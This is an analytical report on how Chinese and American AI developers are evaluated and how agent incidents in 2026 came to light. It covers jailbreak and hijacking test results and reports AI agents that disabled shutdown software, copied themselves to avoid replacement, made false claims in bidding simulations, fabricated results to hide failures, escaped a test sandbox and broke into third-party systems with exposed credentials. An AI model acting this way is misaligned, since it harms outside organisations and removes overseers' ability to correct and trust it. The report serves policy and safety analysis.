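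Z.ai's case also shows that a company may not control what it discloses. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified and said that all of them were already public. It later removed the list from its website, where it now says that future findings will appear through state vulnerability databases. Chinese rules govern how companies and researchers may disclose such flaws, and Colville concludes that even developers who want to publish depend on the government's permission. Z.ai may have made the change to avoid helping attackers, but that explanation fits poorly with its statement that the flaws were already public.

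## What independent tests of the models show

Outsiders see little of how Chinese developers supervise their work, but they can test the developers' released models. Observers disagree about whether the results reveal much about governance. Lingua Sinica thinks they do. In late 2025 it asked how a country so intent on regulating AI could lag on something as basic as making models refuse to explain how to make weapons. Xiaojian Li, whose company Fangcun AI found faults in a DeepSeek model, is more cautious. He told Global Times that his results did not point to problems specific to DeepSeek, and that he wanted to highlight problems common to large models.

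### What open weights allow

Because most leading Chinese models have open weights, outsiders can test them without the developer's permission and repeat one another's tests on identical copies. The developer can't change the model during a test or shut the tester out, as OpenAI did when it closed the accounts of Lingua Sinica's researchers. Li told Global Times that limited access to closed models' internal mechanisms holds back the people who study them.

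Independent tests can also correct a developer's claims. According to DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used some private benchmarks and found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers that favoured China. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the new model did not always inherit this behaviour. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while CTGT's answered that the evidence showed they did. Semafor adds that nobody has produced solid evidence of the hidden backdoors that US officials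 fear in Chinese models. This is some reason to doubt that such backdoors exist, since so many people can inspect the weights, but a well-made one would be hard to find.

But open weights give access only to the model. A downloaded copy of Kimi contains no record of who approved its release or what they knew about its risks. American developers have given a few chosen evaluators some of that information, while keeping their models closed to everyone else.

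### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

In the best-known comparison, from September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

Several tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

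A ratio like this can look dramatic simply because the American rate is low, so a customer should worry more about DeepSeek's own rate. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* gives the underlying rates for one task, in which the attacker wanted two-factor authentication codes. DeepSeek R1 tried to send them in 37% of tests and the American models in 4%, a ratio of about nine.

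CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse than American ones in 2025, but not all later Chinese models share this weakness.

### Later Chinese models

In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar events and documents. Its main test used the attacks that had worked best against each model, and none of them succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, so CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than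 other open models.

The results on misuse were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were accurate.

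Z.ai's success against hijacking makes it harder to infer a company's governance from how its models behave, because Z.ai had no published safety framework and had just received an F for governance from the Future of Life Institute. Either its internal controls are better than its public record, or a company can make a model robust against one kind of attack without being well governed overall.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did less well on safeguards. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks or carry out offensive operations. In a simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and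 was built with a route for the attacker, so the result shows only that K3 can attack small, poorly defended systems.

The Kimi assessment has no comparable result for the safeguards on American models. The testers switched off the outer safeguards that public users face on the closed American models so that they could measure those models' full capability. The assessment therefore shows that Kimi K3 would help a hacker, but not how often an American model would have refused.

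State regulation seems to affect how models handle political content. When CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and it showed minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. One would expect this difference if the company was preparing for registration, which tests political content in services for mainland China, although Chinese-language training data could also explain some of it. Registration sets no pass mark for hacking or biological weapons, and Chinese companies' safeguards in those areas differ widely.

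### Tests by Chinese organisations

Non-American evaluators have found these weaknesses too. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks the capability and safety of models from 15 leading developers worldwide in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

In its first report, on the third quarter of 2025, Concordia found that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores in all four areas. They were also the only two families that always scored above 80 on a test using 31 jailbreak methods. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then safer in hacking, biology and chemistry. Risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan in biology and for xAI's Grok in loss of control. Concordia has a base in Beijing and no obvious national motive for placing two American families ahead of every Chinese one. But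 Grok's result is another reason not to assume that American developers in general are ahead.

Concordia also found that open and closed models were about equally safe overall, except in biology, where open models did notably worse. So a model with published weights need not be worse at refusing harmful requests. CAISI's results for American models support this, because the group included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published. If gpt-oss was in the jailbreak comparison and had complied as often as DeepSeek's model, it alone would have raised the average for the four American models above 20%, but the reported average was 8%.

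Fangcun AI named the developer it tested, unlike the state-backed academy CAICT, which leaves company names out of its safety results. In October 2026 it ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. It used DeepSeek's public interface and received no money, free computing or special access from the company. The model behaved better than earlier V4 versions in scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with only 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

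The difference shows how much a result can depend on a test's wording. The lower figure may reassure customers somewhat, because an operator can add that instruction. But instructions did not always work. During a long task, the same model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere with it.

### Agents that lie and hide failure

Chinese universities have produced some of the most detailed research on how Chinese models behave as agents. A Reuters review of more than 200 documents found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits set for them, The Straits Times reported. Most cases came from controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures. Reuters also included reports from actual training, such as those on the Alibaba-linked ROME agent.

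An experiment from March 2026 simulated bidding for a business contract. Researchers at Peking University, Beihang University, the University of Nottingham Ningbo China and a security lab, 360 AI, told each agent what its product could do and what the customer required, then asked it to bid. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and those running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84%. Reuters reported that American models in the experiment produced similar results, but gave no percentages.

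When the researchers then let the agents learn from earlier rounds, deception by the three Chinese models rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. That rise must use a different measure or starting point, because adding 20 points to any of the three rates would exceed 100%. The scenario is realistic enough, since the Chinese government's May guidance lists bidding among the possible uses of agents.

A team from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested how 11 agents, running on Chinese and American models, handled obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. Agents using models from both countries guessed answers, substituted other sources, simulated results or fabricated files instead of admitting that they could not finish the task. The researchers distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact, because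 these agents had information showing that the task had failed or was impossible.

Researchers at Fudan University reported in March 2025 that a system running on an Alibaba Qwen model had, without being told to, copied itself to another computing environment after finding out that it was going to be replaced. The experiments took place under controlled conditions, and no agent escaped.

Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told Reuters that these were the same warning signs American labs were seeing, "in less capable systems". The tender and concealed-failure studies also tested American models and found similar behaviour. The likely cause is how developers in both countries train agents. Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, told Global Times that reinforcement learning can lead models to strategies their developers did not anticipate, some of which cross boundaries set by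 people. These studies are therefore a poor basis for ranking the two countries. They do show that Chinese developers face some scrutiny at home, because Chinese researchers published unflattering results about the country's best-known models.

### Two outside tests of Moonshot

In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment developed by Britain's AISI while the American firm Frontier Security was testing the model's defensive hacking skills. It reached the internet and found the solution to its task on a public website, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. The model didn't need sophisticated hacking to get out because the environment was badly configured, and it did not break into anyone else's systems.

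Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that the public version of Kimi lacks guardrails and is therefore "a very good hacking model" (quoted in *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, The Straits Times). That is a fair criticism of the product. According to Engadget, the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved unreleased models or models with deliberately lowered safeguards, whereas anyone can download the Kimi K3 that Frontier tested.

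However, Frontier's researchers warned that other models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. If so, the test is weak evidence that Kimi K3 behaves differently from its American rivals. Frontier also ran the model itself, so the episode doesn't show how Moonshot confines its own agents.

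Mindgard, a British security company, provided better evidence about Moonshot itself. In July 2026 it got Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to discuss biological weapons and killings despite their safeguards. According to 24 Chasa's *Китайски AI модел е дал инструкции за биологични оръжия и убийства*, a Bulgarian article based on BBC reporting, Mindgard notified Moonshot on 27 July, sent more information about a week later and published its findings on 12 September. Moonshot asked for further details only after the BBC had approached it for comment.

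Moonshot then began an internal review. It said it welcomed independent assessment, and told Mindgard that its models usually refused such requests in Moonshot's own tests. It also criticised Mindgard's decision to publish, according to Ynet's *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת*.

Mindgard has a commercial interest in alarming results, and it did not establish whether the answers would have helped an attacker in practice. Moonshot's delay is more revealing than the jailbreak, because researchers still find ways around the safeguards of models from many countries. A company with a good process for outside reports should follow up a warning about biological weapons in less than seven weeks. This is only one case, but it provides evidence about the company's conduct as well as its model.

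### From a model to its maker

CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. It evaluated DeepSeek in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI found that the capability gap is widening, but the article points to an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis in which the gap stays roughly constant.

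Still, CAISI has published results that favor Chinese companies, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. It also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had committed to those benchmarks in advance. Concordia found that the GPT and Claude models had the strongest safeguards, which is another reason to take CAISI's safety results seriously. Politics probably influences which models CAISI tests and how officials announce the results more than it influences the measurements.

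A more serious problem is that CAISI ran the downloaded GLM-5.2 without any added filters but compared it with American models that had all their public safeguards, including classifiers that screen for dangerous subjects. CAISI warns that tests of the Chinese developers' own services could give different results. Its method suits a business that plans to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it can't show how well Z.ai protects its hosted service. This objection is weaker for DeepSeek, because Lingua Sinica's researchers got dangerous instructions from the company's own website in about five minutes, although its filters were presumably active. They noted that AISI had needed up to seven hours to break the safeguards of some unnamed models.

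Good results are less reliable when a model detects that it is being tested. Fangcun cautioned that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often seemed to detect this. If detection changes a model's behaviour at all, it presumably improves it, so a failure under those conditions is more informative than a success.

Weak safeguards can also reflect a lack of money, staff or computing power. The leading Chinese companies earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, and thorough safety testing is expensive. But a company that lacks the resources to secure a model can still delay its release or keep the weights private, and governance is supposed to constrain the decision to release it anyway. If a developer knew about a problem and several versions still tested poorly, that would therefore be much stronger evidence of weak oversight than one bad score.

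Open release makes that decision more consequential because the developer loses most of its later control over the model. Ynet reported that Anthropic said recently it had detected and disrupted attempts to use one of its models for malicious activity that could support biological weapons development. Moonshot cannot do the same for copies of Kimi that run on other people's computers.

Moonshot seems to have considered this when it developed Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October it said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. In Moonshot's own test, the model scored 81% on finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with that data. Outsiders had not verified these claims when Moonshot announced them. They can measure K3.1 Pro's hacking skill once they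 have its weights, but they would also need the other version to confirm how much Moonshot reduced that skill.

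## Which incidents are known, and how they became known

Incidents during a developer's own training and testing are better evidence about its controls than independent tests, whose conditions the tester chooses, if somebody reports the incidents. The table lists the main cases made public in 2026, with disclosure delays counted from the first day of the event. For four of the Chinese cases, the delay is unknown because Reuters and the analyst Alex Colville give the date of the developer's report but not of the event.

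| When | Developer | What its agents did | Breach of a third party? | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Entered the systems of three organisations | Yes | Anthropic, 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Entered Hugging Face's systems and accounts on four other services | Yes | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 5 days; 10 days |
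| 18 July | Anthropic | Sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | No | Anthropic, 9 October | 83 days |
| By September | OpenAI | Entered an Australian government health portal | Yes | Australian government, September | Unclear, but OpenAI admits telling Australia late |
| Reported by March | Alibaba-linked ROME team | Connected to an outside machine and mined cryptocurrency | None found | The developers | Unknown |
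| Reported in 2026 | Moonshot | Crashed the company's own systems | No | Moonshot | Unknown |
| Reported in 2026 | Xiaomi and Z.ai | Looked for answers outside the test environment | None found | The developers | Unknown |
| Reported in September | DeepSeek | Forged instructions, reached a forbidden website and brought down internal systems | None found | DeepSeek | Unknown |
| 28 September–8 October | Tencent | Tried repeatedly to extract data from Alibaba's map service | Not of the map service | Swarmchasers, 4 October; Tencent, 16 October | 6 days; 18 days |

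Meta's summer disclosure belongs with the American cases, which as a group are more serious than the Chinese ones. No Chinese developer's agents are known to have broken into an outside organisation's systems, although Tencent's used someone else's credentials.

### Who revealed the American cases

Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known incident, was the first to report it. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by AI agents into part of its production systems. Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and had informed law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible or which model the agents were running on.

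To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it ran on its own servers. The attack turned out to be an accident caused by an American developer.

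OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own and said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. It reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

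The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI had noticed something and was willing to contact the victim. But Hugging Face had already gone public and informed the authorities before OpenAI's announcement, so the announcement is weak evidence that OpenAI would have published an incident nobody else had noticed.

On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, as well as a few accounts during other tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributed the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. Drawing on the technical report published that day, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led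 to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months before it.

METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning signs in May and June, which reflect worst on OpenAI's management, fell outside that period, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of them.

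Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It did this after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and staff had identified all three intrusions by the next day. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

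In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. The models had instructions to attack a fictional target, and Anthropic had wrongly told them they had no internet access.

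Anthropic describes these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is plausible, but it is also the more comfortable explanation for a company that sells the models. The operational failure was considerable, because the earliest intrusion had gone unnoticed since April. The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either, and without Anthropic's review the public would probably never have heard of them.

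Anthropic deserves credit for publishing, but it began the review because of OpenAI's disclosure, which followed Hugging Face's. If Hugging Face's security team had been less alert in July, several of the American cases might still be unknown.

Australia's government announced in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, The Straits Times reported. Unlike most victims, Australia could question a foreign company's executive in public. OpenAI's chief strategy officer later apologised at a livestreamed parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and acknowledged that the company should have told the government sooner, according to Colville.

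On 23 September, outside researchers at Transluce described further activity by agents that had tried to exploit weaknesses at three public data providers, including a university library in New Mexico and an Australian health statistics body. They linked some of this activity to agents that researchers had previously attributed to OpenAI. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) reports that Transluce saw no successful attempts but used incomplete public records.

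None of the cases in the table first became public through an employee or a journalist's investigation. This qualifies the argument that whistleblowers and a free press make American labs easier to supervise. Whistleblowers and journalists have put a lot of pressure on the companies after incidents, but the incidents became known because somebody checked the logs.

### What Chinese companies have reported

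The most striking Chinese report concerns ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba. Its developers themselves disclosed that it had, without instructions, connected an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped it, and there was no evidence that it had established itself on the outside machine. Wider media coverage followed in March.

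Developers admitted to more incidents in the technical papers that Colville reviewed. DeepSeek's agents reached the code-sharing website GitHub although the company had tried to block their access, and they brought down internal systems. DeepSeek said it had tightened its access controls in response. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 had sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". The phone maker Xiaomi and Z.ai described agents that used the network access they had been given to look for answers elsewhere.

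Colville found no paper disclosing that an agent had broken out of a properly secured test environment or caused a security incident in someone else's systems, and no outside evaluator had produced evidence of either. The lack of reported breakouts is less reassuring than the lack of reported incidents in other people's systems, because an environment that an agent can leave easily doesn't count as properly secured. Anthropic's agents also reached the internet through a connection that somebody had left open by mistake.

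Anthropic's cases are worse than DeepSeek's mainly because Anthropic's agents attacked real companies once they were online, while DeepSeek's went to a public website for answers. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents both defeated isolation that was supposed to work and broke into another company.

Technical papers are also a poor substitute for incident reports, because they are likely to cover minor, internal failures much better than serious, external ones. Engineers write these papers to explain how they trained a model, and have a professional reason to describe an agent that cheated on a task or crashed a server. If an agent had broken into another company's database, the developer's lawyers would probably want to review the paper first.

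### Cases that others exposed

Tencent's case became known without the company's help, when Swarmchasers, a loose group of researchers who had met at an AI hackathon, found signs of the agents in the public records of a web security service. Transluce had used records from the same service to find the activity it partly linked to OpenAI, so this method works on developers in both countries.

The researchers published preliminary findings on 4 October, based on 2,048 records. They said the link to Tencent was uncertain because anyone can rent space on Tencent's cloud. Their full report followed on 14 October, and Tencent's statement two days later settled who was running the agents.

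The tasks were ordinary. According to TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*, a typical one was to find out which entrance visitors to Chengdu Zoo used most. Swarmchasers eventually recorded 2,818 attempts to get data from Alibaba's Amap, most of which failed. The Indian Express reported that Swarmchasers found no evidence that the agents had got past Amap's main protections.

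More troublingly, the agents used access keys they had found in publicly available code, and one key, which another company had exposed, returned real data. The researchers could not tell whose account paid for those requests. OpenAI included its own agents' use of exposed credentials in its list of affected accounts. By that standard, Tencent's agents also misused a third party's access, although the known consequences were trivial.

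Alibaba declined to comment, but Chinese media covered the case. ifanr's *顶级白帽跳槽智谱，用AI挖微软漏洞，微软还得说谢谢* (2026), published on 15 October, described the agents' attempts and named Tencent's cloud a day before Tencent admitted anything.

In September, Chinese users wrote on social media that ZCode, Z.ai's coding assistant, was uploading their entire code repositories to overseas cloud servers without consent. Z.ai apologised on 18 September and had disabled the features behind the uploads by 21 September, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue*. The cause was a badly designed product feature rather than an agent acting outside its instructions, but the incident shows that Chinese users can force a major developer to respond within days.

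A company called Chengming Technology said ZCode had uploaded six of its workspaces, including passwords and employees' personal information, then withdrew the claim and said its evidence was wrong. Chengming may simply have made a mistake. Z.ai said that the security firm NSFOCUS and a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry had confirmed that users' code had been deleted. Users could not check this because only Z.ai held the key to the encrypted files.

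Z.ai also published ZCode's source code so that outsiders could inspect it. *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026) reports that the researcher who had found the problem said the commit history, a record of every past change, was missing. Without that record, outsiders can examine how the program works now but can't tell when the company added the uploading feature or how it changed.

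### What companies must report, and to whom

The law did little to bring about the American disclosures. Colville points out that no comprehensive federal rule requires American developers to tell the public about such incidents. China, several US states and the European Union require developers to report some incidents, but mainly to authorities.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
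| China's cybersecurity incident measures (2025) | Network operators, for serious incidents | Provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector regulator and police | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
| China's vulnerability rules (2021) | Makers of the affected product | Industry ministry | 2 days |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
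| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |

China's deadlines are the shortest, but its 2025 measures were written for conventional cybersecurity incidents. An ordinary company must report an incident only if it reaches a threshold such as a leak of personal data on a million people or direct losses of 5 million yuan. The few hundred rows of data that Claude reached would fall far below the first threshold. The duty also applies mainly to the organisation whose network suffers the incident. A Chinese developer whose agent broke into a foreign company might therefore have no clear obligation under these measures to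 report it.

California's law covers AI developers specifically but defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the definition's four categories require that death, injury or catastrophic harm has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's incident might fall into the fourth category, but Anthropic's three intrusions probably would not, because its models did not set out to deceive the company.

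Of these, only European law could apply to developers in both countries for the same conduct. A Chinese company that offers a sufficiently capable model in the EU must report serious incidents to the AI Office, just as an American one must, even if it publishes the model's weights.

None of these rules requires reports to authorities to be published. California's public-records law does not cover the incident reports the state receives, and the state will release only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027. The Chinese measures do not require public disclosure. So authorities in either country may know about incidents that the public has never heard of.

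Governments can also tell each other about incidents. The September summit between Trump and Xi created a channel for reporting AI incidents, but according to The Korea Times, Beijing declined a Pentagon call on an existing crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon dispute. Even if the new channel works, outsiders may not learn what is reported through it.

### Z.ai's vulnerability ledger

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai launched a list of software flaws on 14 August and claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws in other organisations' software. Z.ai later decided to take down the list and use state databases instead, a decision Colville attributes to government control.

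A copy of Z.ai's ledger shows a total of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the flaws critical or high in severity. Only 53 of the total, about 2%, had become public. Z.ai's statement that the listed flaws were already public may have been true of those it described in detail, but concern about helping attackers is a more plausible reason for removing the ledger than that statement suggests.

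Chinese law may be another reason. Under China's 2021 vulnerability rules, people who find a flaw generally may not publish it before the product's maker has a fix. They also may not share undisclosed flaws with any foreign organisation or individual except the maker. A cautious Chinese lawyer would worry about publishing a list of thousands of unfixed flaws, even if it gave few details.

These rules were already in force when Z.ai put the ledger online, so they do not explain why it changed its mind. An official may have intervened, or the company may have reconsidered the risk. Neither Z.ai nor the government is known to have published an order or an explanation. State databases were also already involved, since five of the six public flaws on the ledger's front page carried a number from one.

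Reporting to foreign companies has not necessarily stopped. In October Microsoft credited Yuki Chen, a well-known Chinese security researcher, for a flaw he found "using GLM from z.ai", according to ifanr. Around the same time, Chen announced that he had joined Z.ai. To get this credit, a researcher must report the flaw to Microsoft and wait for it to confirm the flaw, which fits the exception in Chinese law. But Chen may have submitted his report before the ledger disappeared.

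The ledger's removal is reasonable evidence that Chinese developers face constraints when they publish vulnerabilities. It is much weaker evidence about incidents, because the ledger covered flaws in other people's software, not the behaviour of Z.ai's own agents. Z.ai did admit its failure with ZCode, but only after users had exposed it.

### Would a break-in by a Chinese agent become known?

Colville argues that if a serious incident happens in China, the public is less likely to hear about it from either the developer or the victim. Managers and the officials above them decide what a developer publishes, and public information about emergencies has declined under Xi Jinping. The victim can report to the authorities and say nothing in public. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the victim published first and the developer followed.

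Chinese companies have volunteered accounts of agents misbehaving inside their own systems. But outside researchers revealed the only known case of a Chinese developer's agents causing trouble for another company, and Tencent confirmed it only after the researchers had published. American companies have also disclosed incidents under pressure, but Anthropic revealed three intrusions that the known victims had not noticed, and no Chinese developer is known to have done the same.

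The argument about victims depends on where the victims are. Colville would predict Alibaba's silence about Tencent's agents, since both are large Chinese companies, although a company anywhere might prefer not to discuss an embarrassing dispute with a rival. The developers who complained about ZCode are a counterexample, since they spoke openly on Chinese social media and got results. But they were many individual customers with their own evidence, which made them harder to ignore or silence than a single company.

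Victims outside China have no reason to follow Chinese reporting practice. Hugging Face published its account without knowing who had attacked it, so it would presumably have done the same if the agents had belonged to a Chinese developer. Agents from Chinese companies also visit foreign websites, and several have looked for answers on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. An easily noticed attack on a foreign company would probably become public even if Chinese officials wanted it kept secret.

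But a foreign victim may be unable to identify the attacker. Hugging Face learned that OpenAI was responsible because OpenAI contacted it. If the developer had been Chinese and had kept quiet, the public might know only that unidentified agents had attacked a well-known platform. Outside researchers could sometimes trace the attack, as Swarmchasers did, but its first report could not rule out that another customer of Tencent's cloud was responsible.

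Foreign evaluators can also find misbehavior in a Chinese model without its developer's help, as Frontier Security did with Kimi K3, but they cannot uncover incidents that happen inside the company or involve unreleased models.

Colville's concern therefore applies most strongly to intrusions that victims do not notice, and to those where both the developer and the victim are in China. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's agents entered did not know until Anthropic told them. If a Chinese developer's agents had done the same, the victims could not have reported the intrusion unless the developer told them, even if they were free to speak.

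## How much the absence of reported Chinese incidents proves

The public won't hear about an intrusion if nobody notices it, or if the developer notices and keeps quiet. The absence of reported break-ins by Chinese AI agents is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. How much weaker depends largely on the publication probability, the chance that someone would have detected an incident, reported it and made it public.

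Nobody has measured this probability for AI developers in either country. All the inputs to the calculations below are illustrative, so the results show only how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions.

### From silence to the chance of an incident

Here, an incident means a break-in by a Chinese developer's own agents into another organisation's systems during 2026. The Tencent case falls just short of that, because its agents misused an exposed access key but did not get past the map service's main protections. Let p be the probability someone would give to at least one incident before looking for reports, and let d be the publication probability.

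Silence can come about in two ways. Either an incident happened and stayed hidden, which has probability p(1 − d), or nothing happened, which has probability 1 − p. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the hidden incident's share of the total:

P(incident | silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

If the probability that an incident happened is p = 0.5 and the probability that it would be reported is d = 0.8, then the probability of an unreported incident is 0.1 and the probability of no incident is 0.5. When no incident is reported, the probability that one happened falls from 0.5 to 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. With d = 0.1, it falls only to 0.45/0.95, or 0.47, so the absence of reports is almost no evidence that nothing happened.

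| Probability before looking (p) | After silence, d = 0.8 | After silence, d = 0.33 | After silence, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The starting probability, p, matters as much as d, and reasonable people will choose different values for it. Three of the five leading American developers disclosed break-ins in 2026. That would justify a high p if Chinese companies were running the same tests on equally capable models, and a lower one if they were not. Unless d is high, people who start with different values of p will still disagree after months without a reported Chinese incident.

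The value of d can be low even if nobody conspires to hide incidents. Someone has to detect the incident, that person has to report it to somebody who could act on it, and one of them has to publish it. If the chances of these steps are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, each given that the previous step happened, d is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. A company with fairly good monitoring and fairly honest staff could therefore still publish only one incident in ten.

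That chain describes only the developer's route to publication. Victims and outside researchers can also make an incident public. If the developer's route has a 0.1 chance of working, the outside routes together have a 0.3 chance, and the two are independent, d is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. Tencent's case became public through an outside route.

The value of d also differs between kinds of incident. The absence of reports is decent evidence against a conspicuous attack on a foreign platform, but almost no evidence against a quiet intrusion within China.

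### From incidents to governance

Even knowing for certain whether incidents occurred would not settle which side is better governed, because a careless developer can avoid them for a year by luck. The next step is to ask how likely it is that no incidents would be reported under good governance and under bad governance.

Let r be a developer's number of incidents per unit of exposure, E the amount of risky activity it is exposed to, and d the probability that an incident is published. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the expected number of published incidents is rEd and the chance of seeing none is exp(−rEd). For illustration, suppose r is 0.5 for a well-governed developer and 2 for a badly governed one, and E is 1 for both. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing no published incidents under good governance divided by the chance under bad governance.

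| Publication probability | Chance of silence, well governed | Chance of silence, badly governed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for both | 0.67 | 0.20 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 for both | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 0.8 if well governed, 0.1 if badly governed | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Someone who began at even odds would end up 77% confident of good governance in the first row, 54% in the second and 45% in the third. In the third row, the absence of reported incidents is slight evidence against good governance, because the badly governed developer has four times as many incidents but publishes hardly any, while the well-governed one publishes most of its incidents.

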